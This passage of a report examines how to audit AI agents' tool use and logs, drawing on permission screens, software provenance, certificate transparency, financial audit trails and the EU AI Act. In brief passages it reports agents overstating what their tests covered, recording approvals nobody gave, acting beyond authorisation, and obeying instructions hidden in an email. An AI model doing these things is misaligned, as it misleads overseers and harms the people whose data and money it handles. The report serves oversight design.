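Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two sessions with Codex. In the first, the agent analysed air-quality data and reported how pollution changed over the day. A reviewer could trace that finding to the chart and tables behind it, then to the script that produced them, including its first failed run and the repair. A table of missing data appeared alongside the results, so the reviewer could also judge whether the data were good enough to support the finding.

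In the second session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks, and reported one passing test run in its final message. The graph showed that the agent had first run a set of tests covering the main behaviour, then noticed that it had not handled missing nodes properly, written a fix and tested it separately. The message was accurate, but only the graph showed which test supported which part of the work. That information would have helped with many of the overstated claims that Yang and colleagues found, where the tests were real but did not cover what the agent said they did.

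These case studies show what LEDGER can display, but Kim and colleagues did not measure how accurate its links are or whether reviewers found more errors with them. They acknowledge that the model drawing the graph can omit links or get them wrong, and they keep the original records visible so that reviewers can check. LEDGER also depends on the harness's transcript. If SWE-agent had dropped two tool calls from that transcript, the graph would also lack them, so an auditor should compare the transcript with an independent record before relying on the graph.

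## What does experience with software records teach?

Phones, software packages, website certificates and cloud email all had disclosure schemes before AI agents did. Researchers and investigators have since found out who used the disclosed information and what happened when no one used it.

### Permission screens on phones

Early Android phones showed users something close to a tool list. Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions for sensitive functions, such as using the camera or text messages, and each app's developer declared which ones the app might use. Just before installing the app, the user saw the declared permissions and could either accept them all or cancel.

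Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether these screens worked. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others choose and install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in person, four looked at the permissions list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed.

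Few people understood the permissions either. Survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only eight of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, though about half of the answers included at least one correct choice. The design of the screen may have caused some mistakes. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of people thought it allowed charges to their credit card, while 35% thought it allowed calls.

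Repetition probably made people less likely to read the warnings, since about 90% of apps displayed one. Three of the ten people who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it. In a similar study four years later, only 13% of participants opened the permissions, according to *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (2020).

The screens were still useful to a minority. A fifth of the people Felt and colleagues interviewed could describe a specific time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Six of the 25 had learned about permissions from reviews, which far more people read. The researchers therefore suggested that a few informed users could protect the rest by writing reviews. This could also work for a popular agent with a public tool list, but nobody outside the law firm will review the firm's document agent.

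*Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) logged how apps used protected resources on 36 people's phones for a week, and concluded that phones should prompt users about some requests as they occur. Android later replaced the installation screen with prompts that appear when an app requests sensitive data, as *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021) explains.

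People took more interest in individual requests. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) reports a field study in which 95% of participants blocked at least one request and the average denial rate was 60%. But a phone that asked only the first time an app wanted a type of data, and then reused the answer, would go against the user's wishes about one time in seven. People's answers depended on the circumstances as well as the app. This supports narrow grants such as g-5531, which covers one recipient and one file, over a standing permission to send email. Asking at each request does not guarantee attention, though, since few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command.

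Android also enforced phone permissions, so an app without permission to send texts could not send any. Many tool lists are not enforced this way. An agent that can run code may be able to send an email without an email tool, in which case its tool list understates what it can do.

### Component lists and signed build records

*Wild SBOMs* (2025) defines a software bill of materials (SBOM) as an inventory of the third-party components in an application. If a component has a flaw, a customer with these inventories can check which of its programs contain that component. A list of an agent's tools and their versions would serve the same purpose. The US government began promoting SBOMs after an executive order in May 2021, so there has been time to see whether recipients use them.

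Companies have mostly not used software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list a program's components. Williams and Migues (2025), in *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, report interviews from 2022 and 2023 with 61 practitioners at nine companies, all making a particular effort on software supply chain security. They scored each company from 0 (no sign of a practice) to 1 (fully in place). The average was 0.97 for automated security scanning, 0.19 for delivering SBOMs and 0.03 for using SBOMs from others. Nine companies would average 0.03 if one had begun a small trial and the other eight had done nothing. Williams and Migues suggest that the companies may have seen SBOMs as a compliance exercise.

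Those interviews are several years old, but newer work describes similar problems. A literature review, *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), found that most studies reported that SBOMs were not widely used. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) cites earlier research that found the tools for reading SBOMs inadequate. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026), which proposes extending SBOMs to AI agents, says that organisations outside the software industry don't know what to do with the lists. A firm that receives a list of its agent's tools would need software to check it against known flaws, and someone to act on the matches.

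To show how a program was made, which an SBOM does not do, a developer can publish build provenance, a signed statement of which system built the program, from which source code and with which settings. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes two projects that support this. SLSA is a specification for such statements, and Sigstore lets developers sign software with short-lived keys tied to their identity and records the signatures in a public log. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) reports that the main JavaScript package registry, npm, introduced signed provenance in 2023 and that its Python equivalent, PyPI, adopted similar statements in 2024. However, *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found signed statements for only between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages in the four registries it examined.

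Even where the evidence exists, it protects only people who check it. On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and published two malicious versions. For three hours, anyone who installed axios without specifying a version got a malicious one. VentureBeat reported that the malicious versions had no provenance and that nothing rejected them for lacking it. Datadog Security Labs found another warning sign in npm's public data, where the publisher had changed from the project's automated system to a person's login.

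Pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has an optional setting that makes this check automatically and refuses any release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested the setting on the latest versions of the 1,000 most downloaded packages. The setting blocked 16 of them, 14 because of one legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Of 4,516 public projects that use the setting, 994 have made an exception for that fix.

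The setting would also miss most attacks, because only 17.5% of the attacked packages in Santos-Grueiro's census had earlier evidence to compare with. In a separate set of reconstructed attacks, the setting flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 through by adding evidence. A much cruder rule, waiting a day before installing any new release, would have kept out 36 of the 41.

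A firm could run a similar check on its agent's tools, with an alarm whenever a tool's publisher or signature changed. The npm results suggest that legitimate maintenance would cause many of the alarms, because a hurried repair can leave the same traces as a takeover. To tell them apart, the firm would need a separate record of authorised changes.

Malicious software can also carry valid provenance. In May 2026, attackers got code into the real build process of TanStack, a group of JavaScript packages, and published 84 malicious package files. SLSA (2026) explains that the files carried valid provenance naming the correct source and build process. However, the process had run code its owners never intended to run. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email could likewise leave an accurate, correctly signed log of harmful actions.

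Two of SLSA's recommendations apply fairly directly to agents. At its stricter level, the specification requires build systems to keep signing credentials out of reach of the code they run. Similarly, an agent that can run code should not be able to reach the key that signs its log. SLSA also recommends monitoring for inconsistencies that a signature check would miss. For example, both build runs that published malicious TanStack packages ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes.

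### Public logs of website certificates

Browsers use certificates, issued by companies called certificate authorities, to confirm that they have reached the right website. If an authority wrongly issues a certificate for a domain, that certificate could help someone impersonate the site, and the domain's owner may have no way of knowing. Certificate Transparency addresses this by putting certificates in public logs, built on Merkle trees, that anyone can search.

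On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorised. A pre-certificate is the version that an authority submits to the logs before issuing the final certificate. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) describes how Google found it in the logs. Google and the certificate authority DigiCert both ran logs that contained the entry.

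After an investigation, Symantec reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, affecting five organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more questionable certificates that Symantec had missed, using only the public logs and "a few minutes of work". Google shared its findings with other organisations that decide which certificate authorities browsers and devices trust, so that they could check the evidence themselves.

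The logs would have been much less useful if authorities could ignore them. Since January 2015, Google's Chrome browser had required logging for Extended Validation certificates, for which authorities check the owner's identity more thoroughly. The google.com pre-certificate was in the logs because it was of this type. Google then demanded that Symantec disclose every certificate it issued from then on, according to Slashdot's *Google Threatens Action Against Symantec After Botched Investigation*. SecurityWeek reported that Symantec's certificates could otherwise run into problems in Google's products. A website has little use for a certificate that a major browser rejects, so an authority that issued such certificates could lose its customers.

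In Bovens' terms, browser makers were a forum that could impose consequences, and they could do so without waiting for a court or a new law. Nobody has quite the same power over AI agents, but the services that agents depend on come closest. The law firm's mail gateway could refuse any email without a matching grant, and a payment company could refuse agents that don't keep an independent record. A small service that did this alone would probably lose business to others.

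Certificates are also much easier to publish than tool calls. They are meant for public use, and a domain's owner can recognise one it did not request. The document agent's log contains clients' names and confidential files. The firm could publish hashes of the entries, which would reveal later changes, but an outsider could not search the hashes for a misdirected email. For outsiders to detect that kind of error, the firm would have to give the relevant entries to the people they concern.

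### The logs that exposed the Exchange intrusion

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China broke into email accounts at 22 organisations through Microsoft Exchange Online, a cloud email service. The group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that identify legitimate users. It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains why the State Department was the first victim to notice.

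The department paid for a premium licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Its security team had written an alert, "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual patterns in this log. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June could have been normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft. Someone has to analyse a log for it to be useful, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed this one in detail, partly because it was so large, and that smaller ones would find this difficult.

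Other victims could not examine what had already happened. When the Commerce Department learned of the intrusion, Microsoft turned on premium logging, but this recorded only new events. Microsoft had never collected the earlier entries because the department lacked the licence. Microsoft first reported 21 June as the date the intruders accessed Commerce's data, but audit logs it provided later showed access on 6 June. British investigators had the same difficulty checking Microsoft's account because UK victims also lacked the premium logs.

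Microsoft's own records had gaps too. The company considered 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but lacked the logs to determine which was correct. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation. It soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of that explanation, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. Until then, customers had no record to check and had to rely on Microsoft's inaccurate account.

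The Board recommended that cloud companies stop charging extra for security logs. By default, customers should have logs of all access to their business data, including access by the cloud company itself, for at least six months. For systems that hold signing keys, it recommended keeping logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires.

Microsoft had begun to change its logging before the Board reported. In July 2023, Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* promised standard customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. Microsoft also raised their default retention period from 90 to 180 days, though premium customers kept longer retention and some additional features.

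Delivery took longer. In October 2023, Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quoted a security specialist who said that MailItemsAccessed would not reach standard customers until September 2024. The promised events began to arrive in May 2024, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* (2024), which advised customers to check that their settings captured the events. Microsoft left two types of search event off by default, although it described them as critical for tracking intruders. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a guide to using the new logs (CISA, 2025).

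This is the closest of these precedents to an agent's action history, since both record what someone did with access to a system. Several agent products also reserve their fullest histories for business customers, and some record little until an administrator changes a setting. A law firm that turned on detailed logging after a misdirected email would be in the Commerce Department's position. The Board's standard would suit agents well, particularly its requirement that logs cover the cloud company's own access, because AI providers run some tools on their own servers.

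### Fixed programs and changing agents

Each of these schemes benefited from a stability that agents lack. Every copy of a given version of a package contains the same code, so one expert can examine it on behalf of everyone who installs it. SLSA points out that independent parties can also rebuild a package from its source and, if the build is reproducible, compare the result with the published version. An agent chooses its steps during the run, so two runs with the same request, model and tool list can involve different calls. An expert's review of one run doesn't certify the next, and repeating a run can't confirm what happened the first time. Declarations made in advance are therefore less useful for an agent than for an ordinary program.

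This variety also makes alerts harder to write. The State Department's team could list the applications that normally opened its mailboxes and look for departures from the pattern. An agent that summarises a contract one day and arranges a meeting the next calls its tools much less regularly. The firm might do better to watch something narrower, such as which outside domains receive attachments.

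An agent's tools can also change between runs. A package installed on the firm's computers stays the same until someone updates it, but if the document agent reaches a tool through another company's MCP server, that company can change how the tool works without changing its name. Suppose "send_email" began copying every message to an archive address on 3 March. A component list from 1 March would still look correct, and so would the agent's call on 4 March, because its arguments would not include the archive address. The firm needs to save the tool list and any version numbers with each run, but even these would not reveal a change the tool's owner did not announce. The mail gateway's log would show the archive address.

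## What does record-keeping in finance teach?

Financial auditors routinely check a company's books against the records of banks, customers and suppliers, much as an agent's log can be checked against the mail gateway's. Suppose, for example, that the law firm pays a translation agency $4,800 on 12 March, and its bookkeeper enters the payment in the firm's books.

### How an auditor tests one payment

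International Standard on Auditing 315 (ISA 315) guides auditors in identifying where a company's accounts are likely to be wrong. Zhao and colleagues explain that it distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the records include every event).

To test occurrence, the auditor starts from an entry in the books and looks for outside evidence of it, such as the agency's invoice or the bank's statement. To test completeness, the auditor starts from a payment on the bank's statement and looks for it in the books. Starting from the books would not reveal a payment the bookkeeper never entered, because no sample of entries could include it, however large the sample.

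| What happened | The firm's books | The bank's statement | How the auditor finds the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm paid the agency | $4,800 to the agency | $4,800 to the agency | There is none |
| The bookkeeper invented the payment | $4,800 to the agency | No payment | Looks for the entry on the statement (occurrence) |
| The bookkeeper left the payment out | No entry | $4,800 to the agency | Looks for the payment in the books (completeness) |
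| The money went to someone else | $4,800 to the agency | $4,800 to an unknown account | Compares account numbers as well as amounts |

Auditors prefer to get confirmation directly from the bank, since a bookkeeper could alter a statement before passing it on. The bank can confirm that the money left and which account received it, but only the agency can confirm that it was owed $4,800. The auditor also has to know which banks to ask. If the firm has an account the auditor doesn't know about, payments from it could be missing from both the firm's books and the bank records the auditor checks them against. An agent with a route to the outside world that the auditor doesn't know about creates the same problem.

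Companies also try to prevent bad payments by having one person approve a payment and another make it, and by recording the approval independently. In the law firm, the bookkeeper might prepare the $4,800 payment and a partner approve it in the bank's own system. A bookkeeper who could do both could pay a relative and then record an approval. When the duties are separated, theft requires two dishonest people or a careless partner. The approval has to cover the account number as well as the amount, or the bookkeeper could get the payment approved and then redirect the money. Zhao and colleagues point out that agents often record their own approvals, which means an agent could record an approval that nobody gave.

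Another standard, ISAE 3000, covers assurance work on matters other than past financial accounts, such as a company's claims about its controls. Before accepting such a job, an accountant checks whether there are suitable criteria for judging the claim and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. Suppose the law firm wants an accountant to confirm that it pays only approved invoices. "Approved" needs a definition, perhaps that a partner agreed to the payee and the amount before the money left. The record of the $4,800 approval must also still exist and be available to the accountant. If the firm deletes approvals after a month, the accountant should find out before accepting the job. The US Commerce Department discovered missing logs after an incident. An organisation can avoid this by checking, before it deploys an agent, whether the necessary evidence will be obtainable.

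Financial auditors accept some risk of missing errors, a practice that transfers less well to auditing AI agents. ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (2021), the Singapore version of ISA 315, describes the aim as reducing the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level. Auditors test samples and tolerate errors too small to matter to people who rely on the accounts. In a large firm, a mistake of $4,800 could fall below that threshold. But one confidential file sent to the wrong lawyer may matter a great deal, even if the agent sent thousands of others correctly. Zhao and colleagues leave both sampling and materiality (how large an error must be to count) out of their method for auditing agents.

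### Keeping the original entry

These tests are much less useful if the bookkeeper can rewrite the books before the auditor arrives. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) addresses this in Rule 17a-4, which covers broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The rule used to require broker-dealers to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative, which its *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains. A firm can now use an editable system if the system keeps a complete audit trail from which someone could re-create the original record. The trail must include every change and deletion, the date and time of each, and, where applicable, the identity of the person responsible.

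If a clerk changes the price of a trade from $41.20 to $41.02, the older method keeps the first version in storage. The alternative keeps a trail with the earlier price, the time of the change and the clerk's identity. A hash chain could reveal that someone had altered the entry, but not what the price had been. A firm that protects its agent's log with hashes alone could therefore prove that someone had tampered with the log but be unable to determine where the agent had sent an email.

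The rule also requires a firm to promptly give the SEC true and complete copies of its records and, on request, to provide the records and their audit trail in a reasonably usable electronic format. Before the amendments, the firm also had to engage an outside party that could download the records and had promised to hand them over. Now one of the firm's own executives can make that promise instead. This is cheaper and probably adequate for an honest firm, but it removes an outsider who could have produced the records if the firm refused.

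According to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), the audit-trail requirement applies only to final records that the rules require firms to keep. A firm must protect its daily list of purchases and sales, for example, but not each version of the list as it grows during the day. If a rule for AI agents had the same limit, it might protect the record of a sent email but not the record of a first attempt that was blocked.

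### Whose clock is right?

When computers trade with each other, an investigation can depend on which of two events happened first. The EU's main law on securities trading, MiFID II, requires firms that use high-frequency algorithms to keep accurate, time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancelled ones. Detailed rules under that law also require order records to identify the person or algorithm responsible for the decision to trade. An auditor would want to know much the same about an AI agent.

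Timestamped records from different firms can be compared only if the firms' clocks agree. The EU's 2017 clock standard required high-frequency traders' clocks to be within 100 microseconds of universal time, and clocks used for voice trading to be within one second. The SEC's latest proposal is looser. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), most clocks would have to be within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and those used only for manual orders and allocation reports within one second. Firms would check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years.

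If two firms' clocks can each be 50 milliseconds fast or slow, events less than 100 milliseconds apart may appear in the wrong order. Agents work too slowly to need such precision, but larger errors could still change an auditor's conclusion. In the law firm's logs, Alvarez's approval comes three seconds before the document agent's entry for the email. If the agent's clock was four seconds fast, the agent acted before it had permission. A firm with no evidence of its clocks' accuracy could not rule this out from those two entries.

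### Following an order from firm to firm

An investor's order may pass through several brokers and exchanges, each with its own records. US regulators used to collect trading data on paper questionnaires known as "blue sheets". In the late 1980s they replaced these with an electronic system that is still in use. But the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that the blue-sheet system contains only completed trades, so it omits cancelled orders.

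Cancelled orders are essential evidence of some kinds of manipulation. In spoofing, a trader places orders without intending to complete them, so that others see false demand, and then cancels them. Each completed trade may look normal by itself, and regulators found that they could not detect spoofing from completed trades alone. This is perhaps the best precedent for including failed and abandoned calls in an agent's history.

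Combining the older sources was slow and prone to error, partly because some records shared no fields that could link them. In 2012 the SEC therefore adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokers, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). They reported that it was fully in place in July 2024.

Brokers and exchanges report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) when they receive an order, send it on, change it, cancel it or execute it. Suppose broker A receives an order for 1,000 shares and labels it A-17. It sends 600 shares of the order to an exchange and the other 400 to broker B, which labels its part B-92. Broker A reports sending the 400 and broker B reports receiving them. The CAT matches the two reports, links the labels and gives the whole chain a single identifier. If broker B later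 cancels its part, an investigator who starts with A-17 can find the cancellation.

Because both sides report each handover, a missing report can show up as a link with no matching record. An investigator would want the same check when one company's agent passes a task to another's, since the second agent's log may not mention the first. However, the CAT depends on reporting duties and detailed common specifications that companies running agents do not have. It also covers only one narrow kind of event, yet took 12 years to go from a rule to a finished system.

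### The price of a complete trail

When the SEC approved the plan for the CAT in 2016, it estimated that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget approved for 2025 was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. Higher trading volumes explain part of the difference. The plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The cost of a shared record for agents would be similarly hard to estimate, because nobody knows how many calls agents will make in ten years.

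The industry also could not agree on who should pay for the audit trail. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding model, mainly because the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges shift their costs to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that the court suspended its decision while the SEC carried out an economic analysis. A two-year replacement divides the cost of each trade equally between the exchange or similar body and the brokers on the two sides. Opponents challenged the funding again in March 2026.

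Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs the CAT, even if several exchanges have the same owner. FINRA complained that this made costs harder to control, because four groups held 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else. To reduce costs, the SEC approved shorter data retention and less processing in March 2026, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). Shorter retention means that investigators cannot examine older data that the system no longer holds.

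Privacy caused as much trouble for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) as cost did. The original plan would have put customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers in the same system as their trades. In 2020 the SEC let the operators leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of individual US customers, and in January 2026 it ended the collection of customer information altogether. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that, even so, the head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". A lapse involving sensitive data at the SEC had strengthened the critics' case.

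The CAT still works without the names because it gives each customer a coded identifier, which lets a regulator with a specific purpose follow one person's trades across several brokers. The regulator has to ask a broker to learn who the person is. This is slower, but anyone who broke into the CAT would find trades without names. A shared record of agents' actions could likewise keep linked events in one place and identities in another.

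The future of the CAT is unsettled. In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it should abolish the system. On 20 November it proposed to take over the CAT itself, pay for it with money from Congress and withdraw Rule 613. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data directly to the SEC or an organisation it chose. Randall says the plan would remove more than $100 million in annual operating costs. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the present arrangement continues until the SEC adopts a final rule. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* supports direct control, citing the CAT's privacy risks, cost overruns and "insular decision making". SIFMA represents securities firms, which have paid some of the bills, so it is not a neutral judge of the costs. The dispute is mostly about who should run and fund the CAT and what it should contain. Neither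 the SEC nor SIFMA is now proposing that regulators return to separate, unlinked records.

### Knight Capital's unread warnings

On 1 August 2012 a trading system at Knight Capital, a US broker-dealer, sent millions of unwanted orders into the market. The incident cost the company $460 million and almost bankrupted it, according to Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* (2013).

Knight's order router received large "parent" orders and divided them into smaller "child" orders for the market. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight changed the router's code, but a technician did not copy the new version to one of the servers, and no second technician checked. The old code on that server was supposed to stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent order. But Knight had earlier moved the function that counted the filled shares, and had never retested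 the old code. The server therefore kept sending child orders long after the parent orders had been filled.

The SEC was able to reconstruct all this in detail. Its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the untested change back to 2005, seven years before it caused any harm. It also describes 97 automatic emails referring to the router and an error, which went to Knight's staff before the market opened that morning. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. During the 45 minutes of faulty trading, Knight's staff removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began to run the defective old code too, which made matters worse.

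The records helped establish the cause and which firm was responsible, but they did not protect Knight. The 97 emails were accurate and came early enough to help, but the people who received them probably took them for routine system messages. Comparing the code on all the servers would have given a better warning, because it would have identified the server that was different.

Even a well-designed warning has to reach someone in time, which is why the SEC's case concerned controls and not record-keeping. The market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to limit the risks of their access to markets. SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges that its safeguards were inadequate and that it had not properly reviewed them. A cap that automatically blocked further orders could have contained the loss even if nobody had read the messages. Similarly, when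 an agent can make payments faster than a person can read about them, a log might explain the wrong payments already made, but only a limit on the agent's authority would prevent more.

### Agents that trade and pay

Financial regulators have begun to apply this experience to AI agents. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) treats them as a new topic. The risks it lists include agents acting without a person's approval and going beyond what the user intended or authorised. The announcement on Business Wire adds that complicated, multi-step tasks can make outcomes hard to trace or explain.

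For generative AI in general, FINRA's report suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people review the results, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). These steps would give an investigator part of what they need. A log of prompts and outputs might show that a customer asked a broker's agent to "reduce my exposure to airlines" and that the agent replied "Done", but not necessarily which shares the agent sold. The broker's order records would show the sale, but perhaps not the request behind it, so the firm needs a common identifier in both sets of records.

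Brokers have one advantage over most companies that use agents. The exchange keeps its own record of every order it receives, so an agent cannot trade there without creating evidence outside the broker's control. The agent may leave no such evidence when it reads a customer's file or drafts advice.

When an agent buys something, the seller or bank also needs a way to tell that a person agreed to the purchase. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has authorised. When the user is present, the seller signs a cart that lists the goods and the price, then the user checks and signs it. When the user is absent, the agent relies on an intent mandate that the user signed earlier, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. Another mandate shows the bank and the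 payment network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

Suppose Alvarez uses an agent to order the $4,800 translation. A signed cart would list the seller, the document and the price. It would prove that somebody with access to Alvarez's signing key authorised those terms, and that nobody had altered them since. If the translation agency later charged $5,800, the signed cart would be strong evidence against it. The signature requirement also separates duties, much as the firm's accounts department does, because the agent can make the payment but can't sign for Alvarez unless it has access to the key.

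An intent mandate proves less about the purchase itself. Alvarez might authorise "a certified translation for under $5,000 by Friday" and get one from an agency the firm stopped using last year. The agent would have stayed within the mandate, and the signature would be genuine, but Alvarez never agreed to that agency. Tighter conditions would reduce this risk, but they would require Alvarez to anticipate every unacceptable purchase.

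Neither kind of mandate can show that Alvarez read or understood the terms, which is a serious gap given how little attention people pay to approval prompts. Nor can a signature rule out that someone else was using Alvarez's phone. The mandate also doesn't show that the agency delivered the translation, or that the agent made no other payments without a mandate. To check for those payments, the firm would still have to go through its bank statement. If Alvarez rejects a purchase that the mandate allowed, the signature shows what the agent had authority to buy, but contracts, the payment network's rules and the law determine who bears the loss.

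## What do laws and standards require?

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to log what an AI system does, but the duty covers only high-risk systems and does not apply until December 2027. Several draft standards may fill in its details. In the United States, six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors, and in Australia a parliamentary committee has recommended new safety rules that are not yet law.

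### The AI Act's duties on logs

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its logging rules cover high-risk systems, mainly those that do certain sensitive work, such as choosing job applicants, or that protect people's safety in regulated products.

Article 12 concerns how the provider builds the system. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

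- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

Suppose the law firm operates in the EU and buys a second agent to screen applications for trainee posts. For the first purpose, the log might need to show that the agent had begun rejecting nearly all older applicants. For the second, the log would help the agent's provider find out whether the same was happening at other firms, and for the third, it would help the firm's recruiters notice the problem.

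A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan when it first assessed the system and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Adding a tool could be a substantial modification. For example, if someone connected the recruitment agent to a tool that searches applicants' social media, the agent would evaluate them using information that nobody had assessed. This is a reasonable argument for logging every change to a high-risk agent's tool list, although Article 12 doesn't mention tools.

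Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use. Where relevant, these must explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. If the recruitment agent's log marked some applicants "R4", the provider would have to tell the firm what the code meant.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

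The limit to logs "under their control" matters for agents because several organisations may run an agent's tools. The firm must keep the harness's log if the recruitment agent's harness runs on the firm's computers, and the provider must keep the log of any web searches it runs on its own servers. But if a third company runs a tool that the agent reaches through MCP, neither article requires that company to keep logs. Article 25 requires providers to have written agreements with most suppliers of the tools in their systems, covering the information and technical access the providers need to comply. Such an agreement could cover logs, but it may not help if the firm connected the tool itself.

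Six months is also a rather short time to keep logs. An applicant whom the agent rejected on 4 March might not learn of a pattern of bias until October, a month after the firm could have deleted the log. That deletion would be lawful only if six months was an appropriate period for a recruitment system, which is debatable.

Unlike most other measures in this area, these duties will be enforceable. Authorities can ask a provider for its logs, and breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. However, different authorities may supervise the companies involved in the same incident. If one company makes both the agent and the general-purpose model inside it, the EU's AI Office will usually supervise that company, while a national authority will supervise the law firm. An investigation into one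 rejected application could need logs from both the company and the law firm.

### When does an agent count as high-risk?

An agent can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The high-risk uses, listed in Annex III of the Act, include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the recruitment agent is high-risk.

Systems that do a listed kind of work are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. An agent that only converted applications into a standard format might qualify. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means using their personal data to evaluate them automatically. An agent that ranks applicants almost certainly does that. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, confirms that a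 provider relying on the exemption must still document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database.

The document agent is not high-risk because none of its tasks appears in Annex III. The closest entry covers AI used by or on behalf of a court or other judicial authority to help it research and interpret facts and law. A private law firm preparing a client's case is not a judicial authority. The Act's logging duties therefore would not require the firm to keep a record of the email of 4 March, even if that email had delivered a confidential file to the wrong lawyer.

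The Act's categories match the risks of tool use poorly because they depend on what an agent is for, not on which tools it can reach. An agent that can read every client's file and email anyone may have no logging duty, while one that sorts job applications has all the logging duties even if it has no access to the outside world. The Act protects job applicants for good reasons, but it classifies systems by the decisions they influence, and much of the harm an agent can do comes from its actions.

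A firm can also move from one category to the other without buying anything. Suppose a partner asks the document agent to read 300 trainee applications and recommend 20 people to interview, and the firm adopts this as normal practice. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The firm would then be responsible for the logging abilities of software that another company designed. This mistake is easy to make with general-purpose agents, because the same tools that read contracts can read job applications.

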